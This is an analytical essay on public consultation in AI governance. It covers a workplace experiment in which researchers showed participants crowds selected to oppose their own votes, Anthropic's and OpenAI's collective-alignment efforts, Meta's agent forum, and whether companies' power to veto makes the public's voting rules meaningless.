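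The results on losers' consent are weaker than the overall trust score suggests. The visualization raised agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes" by about 1.5 points. Participants' ratings of whether they would view decisions they disagreed with as legitimately created rose by 0.7 points, and their ratings of whether they would still adhere to those decisions rose by 0.1 points. Neither increase was statistically significant after a correction for testing several statements. None of the 15 statements about the process used the word "fair."

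### What the losers wanted to know

In 22 follow-up interviews, the people who had not seen the visualization often had basic questions about the count. One wanted to know who had said yes and who had said no. Another called the process a black box and suspected it was rigged. A participant who had received neither feature said, "If it gave me more with a percentage, I would have believed it more."

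Some participants who saw the visualization accepted losing as an ordinary part of voting. One valued seeing how people had voted, since "usually you don't get to see, you only know the outcome." However, the avatars' positions showed predicted support rather than votes. The predictions matched interviewees' initial votes for or against a proposal 82% of the time.

Some participants saw the numbers and still wanted an argument for the decision. One objected that "because the majority of people supported this" was no reason to adopt a policy, and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. Another asked for a sentence or two about why a proposal had failed. No aggregation rule can supply such an argument by itself. A bridging score, for example, can show that a principle had support in both opinion groups, but not why the principle is good.

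Participants also wanted ways to respond after losing. Several asked for a chance to vote again or to revise part of a proposal. One said they would have to honor the result, then added, "Can I protest it? Can I write letters? Yes."

At least one participant said that if a decision went their way, the organizers must have listened, but if it didn't, they wouldn't feel heard. Organizers can't satisfy such a person by changing the formula for combining input, because someone loses under every formula.

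### The crowd was selected to match the result

Some participants suspected rigging, and the researchers had in fact fixed every outcome in advance. To make the visualization consistent with the decision, they showed supporters of a proposal a crowd that leaned against it and opponents a crowd that leaned in favor.

They did this by giving each interviewee *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, which determined how likely that person was to appear. The weights minimized

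Σ(*w*ᵢ − 1/*n*)², subject to Σ*w*ᵢ = 1, Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ = μ and 0 ≤ *w*ᵢ ≤ 1,

where *n* is the number of interviewees, *s*ᵢ is the person's predicted support and μ is the average the researchers wanted. In other words, they changed the mix of people as little as possible while moving the average to the other side. They aimed for 25% support when a participant had voted for the proposal and 75% when the participant had voted against it. There were not enough suitable interviewees to reach those figures, but the crowds still landed on the required side of 50%.

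| Proposal | Average support shown to people in favor | Average support shown to people against |
|---|---|---|
| $30 minimum wage | 41.1% | 63.3% |
| Domestic applicants first | 44.0% | 67.8% |
| Race and gender in hiring | 31.8% | 54.7% |

Two participants who disagreed about the minimum wage could therefore both have learned that the crowd opposed their view. This was a sensible way to study losing. The researchers kept the profiles true to the interviews and did not alter anyone's predicted support, partly because participants might have noticed that it didn't match what the person said.

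People also reported a better understanding of how the decisions were made when the explanation they had seen was not the real one. One participant at first doubted that the percentages were real, but came to believe the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. The profiles were genuine, but that didn't show they were a fair sample. An organizer with worse motives could earn trust the same way, so a high trust rating is a poor substitute for a full tally that outsiders can check.

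Anthropic published its Polis data, which allows that kind of check. Inclusive.AI went further by recording votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Neither team tested whether seeing a tally made people more willing to accept a result they disliked.

The workplace experiment can't fully answer that question either, because its visualization combined an approximate tally with life stories, voices and prompts to consider other people's views. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of each. Hearing a nurse describe staff shortages may well have increased trust more than the dashed line did. The experiment also had no group of winners for comparison, and nobody's real wages depended on the outcome.

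The findings also may not fully apply to AI behavior. Most people have worked for an employer and can judge whether a stranger's story about low pay is relevant, but fewer have had an experience that bears on how a chatbot should discuss conspiracy theories. Since the decision always came from a supposed majority vote, the experiment can't show whether a different rule would have mattered to participants.

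### Would the vote change anything?

In the political-video experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that some participants doubted whether their decisions would reach a model. Republicans and independents in particular worried about what developers would do after the vote and whether anyone could see what they did. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many participants had these doubts.

Participants had good reason to wonder whether their votes would change the model. It belonged to OpenAI, and the university researchers running the study had no power to change it. The blockchain could prove that nobody had tampered with the votes, but it could not ensure that OpenAI would retrain the model.

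The survey asked participants to rate whether they had some power to affect the future of generative AI and whether developers would be held accountable for flaws or biases in model updates. An open question asked what impact they thought their contributions would have. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel that they could help shape generative AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale (P = 0.007), even though concerns about whether the company would act on participants' input were more common among Republicans and independents.

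One participant wanted ChatGPT to hold votes like this from time to time, so that its developers would get a signal from users instead of making changes on their own. This request is fairly modest because the signal need not be binding, but it assumes that the developers would consider the results.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

Anthropic used the complete public constitution to train a research model, then made a much smaller change to its products. In the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, a widely used model, Anthropic wrote that it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which came from the Collective Constitutional AI research.

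Participants might see this as a success or as a disappointing result from 75 principles. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote mostly as explanatory prose. Tracing an individual public principle through that document is harder than finding it on a list.

OpenAI made a broader commitment in January 2024, when it summarized the grant projects and announced a Collective Alignment team. The team would build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into OpenAI's models, and run pilots to incorporate the grant teams' prototypes. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people as a step toward much broader public input.

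The larger exercise followed that August. Each participant ranked answers to between five and 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, random rankings would have agreed about half the time.

Participants ranked sample answers without reviewing the Model Spec itself, so the 80% doesn't show that the public approves of the document. The comparison also depended on how an AI model interpreted the Model Spec, and OpenAI notes that another model might interpret the same wording differently. Someone could agree with most of the rankings and still think that OpenAI should not be the one writing the rules.

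Most of the disagreement was about the limits of acceptable speech, in areas such as political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn some of these disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them.

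The choice of method could affect what participants seemed to want. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI acknowledges that it could only be sure by asking people about the proposed change and its effects on the model. It also worries that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people would find it hard to interpret. It reports no survey of whether participants shared this concern.

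Internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. They considered product changes already under way, safety policy, and risks that the rankings could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of authority in the Model Spec. The highest levels contain rules that users and developers cannot override, so the public had the best chance of influencing defaults that people could often change themselves. OpenAI points out that defaults still matter a lot, and many users probably never change them.

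In March 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment as a continuing investment and said that many changes to the Model Spec came from public feedback, including efforts to gather democratic input. It also said that the document usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. A participant whose suggestion was adopted might therefore have to wait before seeing any difference in ChatGPT.

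On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because more capable models need to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Changes from the 2025 exercise could have survived under new headings or disappeared in the rewriting. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's position is that it writes the document and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within them.

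### What Meta and its partners reported

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists what participants wanted, such as being told when they are dealing with an AI agent and getting to approve its final action. It does not report any product changes by Meta or the other companies. Meta calls the forum a possible blueprint for further collaboration and says that consultation helps companies understand what people expect.

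The companies may have acted on the findings without saying so. They may also have planned such features already, since asking for approval before an agent makes a payment is a fairly obvious safeguard. Without a public record of what a company intended before the forum and what it changed afterwards, participants can't tell what their weekend of discussion achieved.

Participants in OpenAI's process can more easily check whether the document changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) records that OpenAI's Model Spec had a public version history in November 2025, while no detailed specification was available for Meta's Llama models. A determined participant could compare two versions of the Model Spec, although a changed sentence would not prove that public input had caused the change.

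The table compares what companies reported doing with what organizers asked participants about it.

| Process | Reported use of the input | Did organizers ask participants about its use? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective constitution | A research model, then one principle for Claude 3 | No survey reported |
| Inclusive.AI | No resulting model change reported | Yes, about their influence and developers' accountability |
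| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | Some changes to the Model Spec; others deferred or set aside | No survey reported; OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them |
| Industry-Wide Forum | Findings published; no product change reported | No evaluation questions published |

Participants in Collective Dialogues said whether they expected the organizers to use their contributions appropriately. They were judging how the organizers would create a policy, not whether a company would adopt it.

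### Does a fair count matter if the company can say no?

Critics of these arrangements argue that a fair count means little if the sponsor can ignore the result. A company's veto can make the aggregation rule irrelevant. Suppose a majority count selects proposals A to H, while a bridging rule selects A to F, I and J. If the company adopts only the proposals it already considers acceptable, A to E, its decision is the same under both rules, even though they disagree about four proposals.

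Even with an excellent voting rule, participants in such a process could have no influence over anything the company opposed. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, a news summary of the 2025 exercise, organizations can more readily adopt public input that fits their existing values. That input may matter least to participants with unusual views.

Some of the criticism comes from people who run the forums, including Alice Siu, associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which organizes them with Meta. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) responded to news reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines by criticizing rules that small groups write behind closed doors. Meta had already held two forums on generative AI by then, so consulting the public had not ended the practice she objected to. She wrote that "voluntary experiments aren't enough"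 and called on companies to make public input a regular part of product development and on policymakers to create institutions that encourage it.

Siu argues that the existing forums can be useful even when the public's answers aren't binding, because well-informed members of the public can raise questions that a company's own teams miss. Her argument supports consulting people more often, but it doesn't settle who should decide when a company and the public disagree.

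OpenAI's reply to that question mainly describes the limits of its study. Participants ranked answers to one prompt at a time and did not necessarily consider how a permissive rule might work across millions of conversations. They could want a model to write persuasive political material for one user without considering that someone might use it to target a whole electorate. The sample was also small, and participants had to read English. OpenAI therefore wants more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes.

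This is a good argument against treating 1,000 people's rankings as binding, but a weaker one for letting the company alone judge when the public has overlooked something, because the company also has commercial interests in the answer. Publishing a reason for each rejected proposal would help outsiders tell whether the public had overlooked something or the company was protecting those interests. It would also give participants the kind of explanation that people in the workplace experiment asked for.

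Sharma and colleagues suggest government guidelines and audits to check whether developers carry out what participants decide. It would be straightforward to audit a specific promise, such as adding a principle to a constitution, but much harder to audit a general promise to consider the public's views. Companies would also have to say in advance which decisions they will let the public make.
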